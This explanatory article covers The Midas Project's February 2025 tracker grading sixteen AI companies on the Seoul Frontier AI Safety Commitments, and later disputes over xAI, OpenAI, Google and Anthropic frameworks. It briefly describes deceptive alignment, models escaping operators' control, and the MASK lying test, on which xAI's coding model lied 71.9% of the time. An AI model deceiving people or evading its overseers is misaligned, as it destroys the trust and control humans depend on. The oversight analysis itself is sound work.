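# The Seoul Tracker: The Midas Project's Grades for AI Companies on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments

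## What did AI companies promise in Seoul, and who set out to check?

The Seoul Tracker is an online report card on sixteen AI companies that promised in May 2024 to publish policies for handling the most severe risks of their most capable models. The Midas Project, a small American watchdog nonprofit, released it in February 2025, on the day of the companies' deadline. The Midas Project (2025) found that ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise, and no company earned a grade above B-.

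The companies made the promise to the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The summit was the second in a series of international meetings on AI that began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The promise is officially called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or "the Seoul commitments" for short, and it centres on a kind of document called a safety framework.

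A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. The first ones date from September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Many of their provisions are what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments, in which the company says that if tests show a model has some dangerous ability, it will add certain protections before going further. For example, a company might write that if a model could walk a novice through making a biological weapon, the company will not release it until it has blocked that use and secured the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which are all a thief would need to copy it).

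Few companies had such a document when the summit met. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four that did: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the coding startup Magic, which had not signed in Seoul. The other thirteen signatories had a little under nine months from the summit to write their first framework.

### The eight paragraphs

AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents, has a full copy of the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text opens with the companies' central promise to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly, and to "demonstrate how they have achieved this by publishing a safety framework" before the next summit, in France. Eight numbered paragraphs then explain what "responsibly" means.

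In Paragraph I, companies promise to assess a model's risks throughout its life, always before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider what the model can do, where and how people will use it, and how well the existing protections work. They should also consider test results from outsiders, such as independent evaluators or the government of the country where the company has its headquarters.

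In paragraph II the companies promise to set risk thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and to monitor how close a model is to crossing one. They should take advice on the thresholds from "trusted actors", explain how they chose them, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. Under a closing note, they may define a threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting of use. The note adds that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. This condition matters to anyone who wants to check, and a pledge to avoid "unacceptable harm" would not meet it.

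In Paragraph III, companies promise to describe how they will choose and apply mitigations, which are measures that reduce a risk. The two examples given are changing how a system behaves and putting strong security around unreleased model weights.

Paragraph IV contains the most demanding commitments, which cover what happens when a model's risk reaches a threshold. Companies will set out explicit procedures for that case, and will continue development and deployment only if they judge that the remaining risk stays below the threshold. If no mitigation can achieve that, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". In paragraph V, they also commit to keep investing in their ability to do all this, and to follow standards and the science as they develop.

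The last three paragraphs cover accountability and openness. In paragraph VI, companies promise to follow the first five paragraphs and assign the roles, responsibilities and resources to do so. In paragraph VII, they promise to be open with the public about how they carry out the commitments, and to share what they cannot publish with trusted actors such as their home governments. In paragraph VIII, they promise to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

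In the preamble, the companies separately affirm eight existing good practices, including red-teaming (attacking their own models to find weaknesses), rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and helping users recognise AI-generated audio and images. None of the eight is specific to the framework or has a deadline.

### What an outsider could check

The verbs in these obligations mostly show which ones require companies to write something and which require them to act. Companies must "set out" thresholds, "articulate" how they will pick mitigations, "set out" their procedures and "explain" the role of outsiders. Anyone can look for these in a published policy. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) likewise treats the first four paragraphs as a description of the core contents of a safety framework. Outsiders see little of how companies test models, stay under the thresholds, spend money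 and assign staff. Readers of an excellent framework would therefore not know if the company ignored it, but they could see that a company had broken its word if it published nothing, however carefully it tested its models.

Under the central commitment, the framework is supposed to demonstrate how a company *has achieved* responsible development. Read strictly, that requires a record of what the company already does, so a statement of plans would not be enough. Most people seem to have read it more loosely, and the UK government, in its own summary at the time, also described what companies "will do".

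The wording also gives the companies wide discretion elsewhere. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times, applied to assessment around training, the use of evaluation results, government input on thresholds and the private sharing of information. Much of paragraph II, including the parts on explanation and examples, describes what thresholds "should" have. Companies can withhold information from the public if they judge that publishing it would raise risks or would expose commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit for society. They may also change their approach later if they announce the change and give reasons. Under paragraph IV, the promise to stop depends on the company's own judgment of whether the remaining risk is low enough, although the company has the most to lose by stopping.

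The commitments apply only to frontier AI, defined as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A signatory whose models trail the leaders could argue that it has no frontier models and so nothing to assess. The text doesn't quite settle whether such a company must still publish a framework. But a blanket exemption would be hard to reconcile with the UK government's press release announcing the deal, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), which says the companies "will each publish safety frameworks".

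### The signatories and the deadline

Sixteen companies signed the commitments in May 2024, and four more joined later. The official web page for the text, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records the addition of new organisations on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them the same day. The tracker grades only the original sixteen.

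| Country | Signed 21 May 2024 | Added 7 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| China | Zhipu.ai | 01.ai, MiniMax |
| France | Mistral AI | |

The commitments give the deadline only as "the upcoming AI Summit in France". That meeting, the AI Action Summit, took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, so the companies had until 10 February. Tying the promise to the next summit made sense in May 2024, because governments would be there and had work of their own due. The law firm Freshfields reported in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* that 27 countries and the European Union had agreed in Seoul to work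 on shared risk thresholds and to aim for proposals by the French meeting. In the press release, Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, said he looked forward to discussing Inflection's framework there alongside other companies.

By the time of the Paris summit, its French hosts had other priorities. French officials had already told the Washington think tank CSIS that safety would be one of five topics, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. A month before the summit, *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, still listed continued progress on the safety commitments among three things the meeting needed to succeed. But according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, the organisers left follow-up from the Seoul signatories off the programme, so no session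 required a company to show what it had done to meet its commitments.

No other body had that job either. The promise was voluntary, and the text names no one to receive the frameworks, judge them or penalise a company that publishes none. The accountability in paragraph VI is internal to each company. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of weaknesses in AI governance, groups the Seoul commitments with other voluntary pledges by AI laboratories and finds that their only accountability mechanism is self-reporting, with no outside verification.

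In the same press release, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but thought regulation would obviously have to accompany them. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. The public can only judge this if somebody reads the documents. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that May, said people seemed to pay almost no attention to what the existing policies contained or whether companies followed them. Instead, people usually talked as if a few companies had safety plans and the rest did not.

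### The Midas Project

The Midas Project set out to fill the gap on its own initiative. Tyler Johnston started the group in early 2024 and introduced it on 13 June, three weeks after the Seoul summit, in a forum post, *Announcing The Midas Project* (2024). Johnston had previously worked at The Humane League and the Good Food Institute, two nonprofits that try to change how companies produce food, and the plan for AI came directly from that kind of work.

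The argument in The Midas Project's announcement starts from a market failure. Competition pushes even cautious AI companies to cut corners, and consumers who tell pollsters they worry about AI have no easy way to act on that worry when they choose a product. Johnston considered regulation the most promising remedy but thought it was coming too slowly, and that public pressure might help in the meantime. Animal-welfare groups had got nearly every large American food company to promise to stop using eggs from caged hens, by threatening to expose companies that fell short of what their customers already expected. Johnston added in a footnote that it was unclear how far the food companies would keep those promises, and the same problem later arose with AI companies.

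The first target was Cognition, a startup whose product, Devin, writes and runs computer code with little supervision. The group could not find a published safety policy from Cognition, and the company had not answered its emails, so the campaign called on it to publish a policy based on testing Devin for risks. One commenter objected that Cognition mostly built on other companies' models, whose developers were the greater danger. Johnston largely agreed, but wanted to start with a company too small to ignore the campaign and then move on to larger ones, much as animal advocates had moved from local restaurants to McDonald's.

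The campaign against Cognition did not go especially well. Cognition released an acceptable use policy, which sets rules for customers, but the campaign had demanded something else. In a funding appeal later in 2024, The Midas Project conceded a weak record on its main goal of changing how AI companies govern themselves. The Seoul commitments made the group's work easier. Sixteen companies, including the biggest in the industry, had already agreed in writing to roughly what the group had been asking of Cognition, and had accepted a deadline. A very small organisation could manage to read what the companies published and compare it with what they had promised.

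The group was very small when Johnston wrote the appeal. It had one full-time employee (Johnston), had run its programmes on less than $25,000, and held about $50,000 in cash and pending grants. Most of its money came from individuals, and its largest institutional grant so far was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). On its donation page, The Midas Project pledges not to take direct contributions from companies in the industries it monitors, or money from those companies' leaders. It also reserves the right to refuse any other gift that might compromise its independence.

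That policy addresses one obvious conflict of interest, but it does not make the group a neutral auditor. In the June 2024 announcement, Johnston disclosed a seat on the board of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, although The Midas Project describes itself as pro-technology. Readers of the announcement complained that the group's website did not name its staff. Johnston replied that campaign groups often keep staff names private to protect individuals, and that the group's legal filings would disclose its leadership and funding.

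The tracker appeared on 10 February 2025, as the Paris summit opened. Its maker, posting on the forum LessWrong as tylerjohnston, announced a report card for each company's policy and promised to update it as companies released or changed their policies. Johnston invited corrections and asked readers not to take the grades too seriously, but to treat them as "one opinionated take" on the policies as written and, where evidence existed, as carried out. Johnston was disappointed, finding both compliance and quality much worse than hoped and little sign of the race to the top that was supposed to make voluntary policies worthwhile.

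Nine days later, on 19 February, The Midas Project issued a press release for a wider audience that left out the caveat about the grades. It led with the finding that most signatories had not lived up to every component of the promise, and named Meta, Mistral AI and xAI among them. Jimmy Pham, the group's program manager, urged governments and civil society to make sure companies did not benefit from the reputation a safety promise brings without keeping the promise. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, later gave the tracker's count as six companies that had fully met the commitments, four that had partly met them, and six that had fallen short.

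## How does the tracker grade, and how did the sixteen companies do?

The tracker gives each company a compliance verdict and a letter grade for quality. The verdict shows whether the company fulfilled, partly fulfilled or did not fulfil the promise it made in Seoul. At launch, the letter grades ranged from F to B-.

### What the two marks measure

On its home page, The Midas Project says the tracker assesses "progress across the five key components". Neither that page, the group's press release nor Johnston's launch post lists the components. The Seoul text has eight numbered paragraphs under three broad outcomes, so the group presumably merged some paragraphs or left some out. That choice affects how hard the test is. For example, a company can satisfy a component on thresholds by writing some down, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether it has assigned enough staff to the work.

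The rule for assigning letter grades is also unclear, because none of the three sources explains whether the components count equally or how much missing one lowers a company's grade.

The press release gives part of the standard for compliance. The Midas Project counted ten companies as falling short because they had "failed to publicly fulfill every component". A company therefore needed to fulfill all the components for a full pass, and only public documents counted. A company would get no credit for an excellent internal policy, which seems fair because the promise was to publish.

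The letter grade reflects how good the policy is and, where there is evidence, how well the company has carried it out. Suppose a company says it won't release a model that gives "substantial" help to someone planning a cyberattack. It has set a threshold, so it could pass on that component. But nobody outside the company can tell how much help is substantial, and a grader could reasonably lower the letter grade for that. Anthropic got the highest letter grade, a B-, although it fully passed on compliance.

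OpenAI and Microsoft also passed in full, although The Midas Project found the risk thresholds "vague and non-comprehensive" across all the companies and named these two in particular. On a stricter reading, the two might not have been judged compliant, because the commitments say it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, which is hard if the threshold is vague. The word "should" leaves some room for a more lenient reading, and the group seems to have treated vagueness as a flaw in quality rather than a failure to comply. If so, its count of six full passes is somewhat generous.

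### The results

The verdicts in the table come from a third-party copy of the tracker, and their totals match the count ITU reported. The copy is also consistent with the press release, which listed Meta, Mistral AI and xAI among the companies that fell short. The framework titles come from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an online list of companies' published policies.

| Company | Compliance verdict | Published framework |
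|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Fulfilled | Frontier Model Safety Framework |
| Anthropic | Fulfilled | Responsible Scaling Policy |
| G42 | Fulfilled | Frontier AI Safety Framework |
| Google | Fulfilled | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Microsoft | Fulfilled | Frontier Governance Framework |
| OpenAI | Fulfilled | Preparedness Framework |
| Cohere | Partly fulfilled | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework |
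| Meta | Partly fulfilled | Frontier AI Framework |
| Naver | Partly fulfilled | AI Safety Framework |
| xAI | Partly fulfilled | Risk Management Framework |
| IBM | Not fulfilled | None listed |
| Inflection AI | Not fulfilled | None listed |
| Mistral AI | Not fulfilled | None listed |
| Samsung Electronics | Not fulfilled | None listed |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Not fulfilled | None listed |
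| Zhipu.ai | Not fulfilled | None listed |

The press release gives only one company's letter grade, Anthropic's B-. It reports that six companies got an F but does not name them or say whether they are the six that failed on compliance.

The ten companies with a full or partial pass are exactly the ten original signatories on METR's list. Whether a company is graded "partly fulfilled" or "not fulfilled" therefore seems to depend mostly on whether it has a framework, which anyone can check. Deciding between "partly fulfilled" and "fulfilled" requires much more judgement from the grader.

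Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received half of the full passes. They had a head start because, as METR noted, they already had detailed policies. All three policies included much of what the commitments ask for. In METR's comparison, they set conditions for halting development and deployment if the company's mitigations are not good enough. They also include tests designed to bring out everything a model can do, and rules on when to run them, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment. They are weaker on accountability, because the companies expressed only an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

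The Midas Project praised the same three companies, among others, for addressing specific dangers that AI safety experts had warned about. Some involve people misusing a model to make biological weapons or attack computer systems. Others come from the model itself, such as excessive autonomy or deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing different ones. When a company names these dangers, readers know what its tests should look for, even if its thresholds remain vague.

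Amazon, Microsoft and G42 had no detailed policy when they signed, but all three got a full pass. G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, was the only company outside the United States to do so.

Meta, xAI, Cohere and Naver received the four partial passes. Cohere is a Canadian company that sells models mainly to businesses, and Naver runs South Korea's leading search engine. All four have a framework on METR's list, though xAI's was still a draft in February 2025. The press release does not list the components that Meta and xAI missed, and it does not mention Cohere or Naver.

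The six companies that did not fulfil the promise have little in common. Samsung and IBM are far larger than Cohere, so a lack of resources can hardly explain why they had no framework when Cohere did. Mistral was the only French signatory, and the deadline was a summit in Paris. Inflection's co-founder had looked forward to discussing the company's framework there. The Technology Innovation Institute is a government-backed research centre in Abu Dhabi, where G42, which passed in full, is also based. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original sixteen. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published policies, and none of the six was among them.

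A company with this verdict may still do safety work. Some of the six might have argued that they had no frontier models. The tracker has no separate verdict for that case, so such a company gets the same verdict as one that ignored the deadline.

American companies did better overall. Seven of the nine got at least a partial pass, compared with three of the seven from elsewhere. But the numbers are small, and companies from the same country often got different results. Of the two signatories from South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, Naver got a partial pass and Samsung did not pass.

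Leaving the four later signatories ungraded is reasonable for a report card on the May 2024 promise, but it means that one of them, Magic, gets no credit for its framework, which is on METR's list.

### Meta's and Google's conditions

Shortly before the deadline, Meta published a framework and Google published a revision of its existing one. Both documents contain a condition that worried Johnston.

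In Meta's framework, the condition applies to security for models in the highest risk tier, "critical". Meta says it will limit access to a small number of experts and protect the models from hacking and theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Johnston thought the words "commercially practicable" removed most of the promise's force. Johnston wrote that a company using such a disclaimer might as well promise a million-dollar cheque to anyone who asks, because it would only be promising to act when that suited its interests, which is how companies decide things anyway. Johnston did see some value in companies stating their intentions publicly, since this might help turn the standards into law later.

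Google's condition concerns its rivals. Its framework says that adopting its protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Google argues that some protections benefit society much less unless every company with similarly capable models applies them. This argument has some merit, because if one company guards its model weights well and a competitor leaves an equally dangerous model unprotected, a thief will target the competitor.

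But Google makes the argument only about "certain mitigations", while it applies the condition to the framework's protocols in general. Some risks also don't depend on what rivals do. For example, a competitor's carelessness doesn't make a company's own model less likely to escape its operators' control.

The Seoul text, as AGORA reproduces it, has no exception for cost or competitors' behaviour. Companies may announce and explain a change of approach, but that is quite different from reserving the right in advance not to follow the framework.

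Meta's wording can still fit the promise. If good enough security proved commercially impracticable, and the risk therefore stayed above the threshold, Meta could stop working on the model, as the Seoul text requires. It would break the promise only if it carried on with weaker security. Similarly, Google could decline to adopt a protocol because its rivals had not, as long as it did not then develop or deploy a model whose risk was above the threshold.

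So both companies published a framework, as promised, but the conditions make it hard to know what either would do in the situation the commitments were written for. Paragraph IV commits companies to explicit procedures for that situation, and a procedure that a company may or may not adopt only weakly meets that commitment. Johnston asked whether such policies fulfil a commitment at all, or are closer to a non-binding statement of what a company expects to do. Anthropic had published non-binding plans of this kind for some of its future safeguards. Johnston didn't object to companies doing this, but wanted them to label it clearly.

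The compliance verdicts do not settle the question. Google got a full pass and Meta a partial one, so a condition of this kind evidently did not rule out a full pass by itself. Either Meta fell short for some other reason, or the group thought its condition was worse than Google's.

Conditions like these also weaken an argument Johnston made for voluntary frameworks before the deadline. In a reply to a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, Johnston disputed that companies could easily discard safety policies that became inconvenient. Johnston argued that a company that did so would look hypocritical to its staff, customers and regulators, and might face legal claims if it had used the policy to promote a product or reassure investors. Both pressures depend on the company having clearly broken its word, and a company that invokes a condition it published from the start can say it has not.

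### One group's opinion

In that earlier exchange, Johnston was not ready to write off voluntary safety measures, and told the critic that working for a group that campaigned for stronger self-governance might be a source of bias. The low grades therefore came from a grader who had hoped such frameworks would work.

In the launch post, Johnston considered two ways they might. One was the race to the top, of which Johnston saw little sign. The other was that companies might try different safety practices, and governments could later write the best into law. But Johnston thought the published policies differed mostly in "how vague they can be while claiming to manage risks". If that is right, it weakens the second idea too, because lawmakers can learn little from policies that differ in vagueness rather than in their tests or safeguards.

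Johnston asked readers not to take the grades too seriously, and the warning applies to some parts of the tracker more than others. METR's list supports the finding that six companies had no framework. The choice between a full and a partial pass is harder to check without knowing the five components. The letter grades are even harder to check, because another careful reader could weigh the same faults differently and give Anthropic a C or a B+.

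Another problem with the implementation grades is that Johnston considered a company's conduct only where there was evidence of it, and outsiders get much of that evidence from the companies themselves. A company that publishes detailed test results gives a grader more to praise and more to criticise than one that publishes a policy but not how it follows it.

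## Do the February 2025 grades still describe the companies?

The tracker's simplest finding, that six of the sixteen companies had no safety framework, was still true at the end of 2025. Its grades for the other ten are harder to rely on now, because several of those companies have rewritten their frameworks and xAI released a model that exceeded a limit the company had published about a week earlier.

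The Midas Project does not appear to have changed any grades in response. Johnston said at the launch that the tracker would keep up with new and revised policies. But a March 2026 copy of the group's home page still included the statement that the deadline "has now arrived", thirteen months after it passed. A third-party directory also still dated the latest grades to February 2025. The group may have edited an entry without announcing it, but there is no public record of a dated revision. The grades are therefore best read as a description of the companies in February 2025.

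### xAI and its 50% limit

When xAI got its partial pass, it had published only an eight-page draft, the *Risk Management Framework* (2025). xAI said it expected the rules to apply to "future models not currently in development", which left out every version of Grok then available. The draft's thresholds were placeholders, such as "X%" with a possible figure in brackets. For a test of practical virology, that figure was 15%, less than half of what the best models already scored. xAI said it would choose the real figures later, and planned to release an updated version within three months.

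On 13 May 2025 The Midas Project pointed out that xAI had not published the update. Kyle Wiggers covered the complaint for TechCrunch in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, which gives the deadline as 10 May, three months after the Paris summit opened. xAI's copy of the draft has 20 February in its file name, which might move the deadline to 20 May, but xAI missed that date too. The Midas Project also objected that the draft did not explain how xAI would identify and apply mitigations, as the Seoul commitments require. The TechCrunch article mistakenly places the Paris summit in Seoul, and 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy* quotes the passage without correcting it.

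In July xAI released Grok 4, then its newest model, without the usual safety report, according to Nolan's *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). xAI's finished framework, the *Risk Management Framework* (2025), followed on 20 August and no longer applied only to future models. To be deployed, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and lie less than half the time on a test called MASK.

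MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with what it says under pressure to lie. In one item, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model tells the tourist yes but answers no to the neutral question, it has lied.

The following week xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software. The model's safety report, *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), gives a dishonesty rate of 71.9% but does not mention the 50% limit. xAI wrote in the report that the results "do not currently pose serious concerns" because it had built the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. It also judged the overall risk low because the model was weaker than Grok 4 in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking.

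AI Lab Watch, a watchdog run by Zach Stein-Perlman, described the discrepancy in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, pointing out that the limit applied to deployment in general, with no exception for a model's purpose or abilities. Stein-Perlman told The Information it was concerning that xAI was violating its policy "and trying to do so quietly". xAI's reply also fits badly with another passage in its model card, where the company notes that people can use Grok Code Fast 1 as a general-purpose chat model.

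This was a clear breach, but it is weak evidence that the model was dangerous. AI Lab Watch thinks MASK has almost nothing to do with the worst kinds of misalignment, because a model hiding its goals could behave honestly on the test. The breach is better evidence about xAI, which chose the test and a lenient limit, then went ahead when a model failed.

xAI has revised the framework twice since then, and its two limits have changed as follows.

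| Version | Lying on MASK | Restricted biology and chemistry questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | Placeholder, possibly under 50% | No limit |
| August 2025 | Under 50% | Under 5% |
| December 2025 | Under 50% | Under 5% |
| June 2026 | No limit | No limit |

The December version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), states that it complies with California's new AI safety law, SB 53. xAI kept the wording of the 50% limit and added no exception for coding models. As in the February draft, xAI wrote that the benefits of some releases might outweigh the risks identified using a particular benchmark. That passage would give xAI a better answer to a similar complaint in future.

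xAI's framework of June 2026 is more thorough about procedure. It borrows its terms from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, requires a full risk assessment at least once a year, and commits xAI to develop or release a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. This is closer to paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments than the draft was. But xAI no longer publishes a figure for what is acceptable. It refers to "risk tiers" without setting them out, and the final decision rests on an overall judgement of the evidence. In August 2025 anyone could compare 71.9 with 50. Nobody outside xAI could do the same with the new version, so a grader would have to weigh better procedures against worse thresholds.

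### Anthropic and the commitment to pause

The tracker gave its best grade, a B-, to an Anthropic policy that the company has since revised seven times. The old policy's most important feature was a commitment, described in GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate mitigations in place before a model reached the next level of capability.

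Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, when it was about to apply a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, to its models for the first time. According to Anthropic's version history for the policy (2026), it amended a footnote so that the standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders, or insiders working under pressure from a state. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the revision minor, but an employee could plausibly steal model weights.

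In December 2025 Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53 and other legal requirements. Anthropic said the older policy would remain voluntary and describe what it considered best practice, even where that went beyond the law. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project's newsletter, calls the new document "significantly thinner" than the old one, with tiers of risk but no binding mitigations. The commitment to pause was in the older policy, which the law presumably does not enforce.

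Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the mitigations that Anthropic plans to carry out whatever its rivals do from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it will follow some of them if it can be confident that competitors are doing the same.

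Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. The old thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped. Some protections that later models might need, such as security against the most capable state hackers, could be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic could have defined the later levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would betray the purpose of the policy.

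Anthropic's main argument in the policy is that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, was blunter in an interview with TIME. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes him as seeing little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

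Gallagher reports a different argument from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. Karnofsky said the old policy put great pressure on Anthropic to conclude that its models had not crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions. This is a serious objection to strict commitments when the company does its own testing, but it could also support keeping the commitment and having someone else do the testing.

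Another defence, in the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is fair, but it means the old promise was weaker than many readers had thought.

Anthropic might still get a full pass by the standard the tracker applied to Google, which got one although its framework depended partly on what rivals did. Version 3.0 lacks the unconditional promise to stop that paragraph IV of the Seoul text requires. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but so is any company. But the Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons, and Anthropic published its reasons at length.

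The letter grade is harder to guess, because the new policy is better in some respects. Anthropic must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It also publishes a list of safety goals and grades its own progress, though it says the goals are not hard commitments. The newest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, has the same main parts. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

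### Disputes over OpenAI and Google

The Midas Project gave OpenAI a full pass while calling its thresholds vague, and a year later the two organizations disagreed about what OpenAI's framework meant. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. According to Gallagher, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI wrote at the start of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

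OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only if a model could also work on its own over long periods, and that it had no robust way to test for that ability. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Even if OpenAI is right about what it meant, it may not know when to apply the safeguards, because they would depend on an ability it cannot reliably measure. That is hard to reconcile with the Seoul text's call for checkable thresholds.

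Google's dispute began the same month, when it released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer reasoning. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new evaluations for the update. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that it had done further safety evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch.

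A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had already been running on this new model, so people had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. The timing makes that plausible but does not prove it. Longer reasoning may also explain part of the jump in the score. However, a rise of that size looks like a material increase in performance whatever caused it, and Google's first answer does not explain why the old evaluations were enough. Its second answer, if true, may mean that Google did the tests but did not publish them.

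### The companies with no framework

None of the six companies that failed on compliance seems to have published a framework since. None of them appears in METR's December 2025 count or on its running list.

There is slightly newer evidence for two of them, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which collected evidence until 3 June 2026, covers both. It names five companies that had published or updated fuller frameworks, and neither Mistral nor Z.ai is among them, though either could still have published a shorter document.

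### Watchtower

The disputes over xAI, OpenAI and Google were about conduct, so a check on published documents could not settle them. The Midas Project tracks conduct on a separate dashboard called Watchtower, where it records changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them. It has also published a full analysis of each of the four companies' cases there.

The group compares a sentence from a company's framework with what the company disclosed when it released a model. For Deep Think, it also asked Google questions. This method works best when the framework contains a number, as xAI's did. It works less well with most frameworks, because their commitments are so vague that outsiders struggle to tell whether a company has kept them, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found in a review of twelve.

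Watchtower also depends on what companies choose to disclose. The 71.9% figure came from xAI, but Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 without a key safety report, apparently violating its summit promises, according to Nolan and Kahn's *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025). And Watchtower's findings are still the judgement of one campaigning group. OpenAI and Google both gave reasons for thinking they had complied, and no independent body exists to decide who is right.

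Anthropic's case is different again, because a company that rewrites a rule before the rule applies does not break it. Watchtower can only record and criticise the change. The Midas Project has become more pessimistic about voluntary policies as a result. In 2024 Johnston argued that companies could not easily discard these policies when they became inconvenient. Gallagher's 2026 article quotes a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies could and would discard them, and treats it as correct.

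### New laws

Some governments have made part of the Seoul promise compulsory. SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. According to Anthropic's summary of the law, they must also report on their risk assessments before deploying powerful new models and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They face financial penalties if they break the commitments in their frameworks. New York's RAISE Act also requires companies to publish frameworks and follow them, and the European Union's code of practice imposes similar obligations on companies that sign it. Under SB 53, a breach like xAI's in August 2025 could lead to a fine, although the maximum of $1 million per violation is tiny for companies of this size. The law still lets companies write most of their own standards, so they can reduce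 their legal exposure by promising less. Its future is uncertain because the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing a federal requirement to publish a framework.

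## How was the tracker received, and do other scorecards agree with it?

The tracker drew little public response, but a report by ITU, a United Nations agency, used its totals as a sign of "uneven corporate engagement" with the Seoul commitments. The passage, which is about AI summits, credits a civil society tracker without naming The Midas Project.

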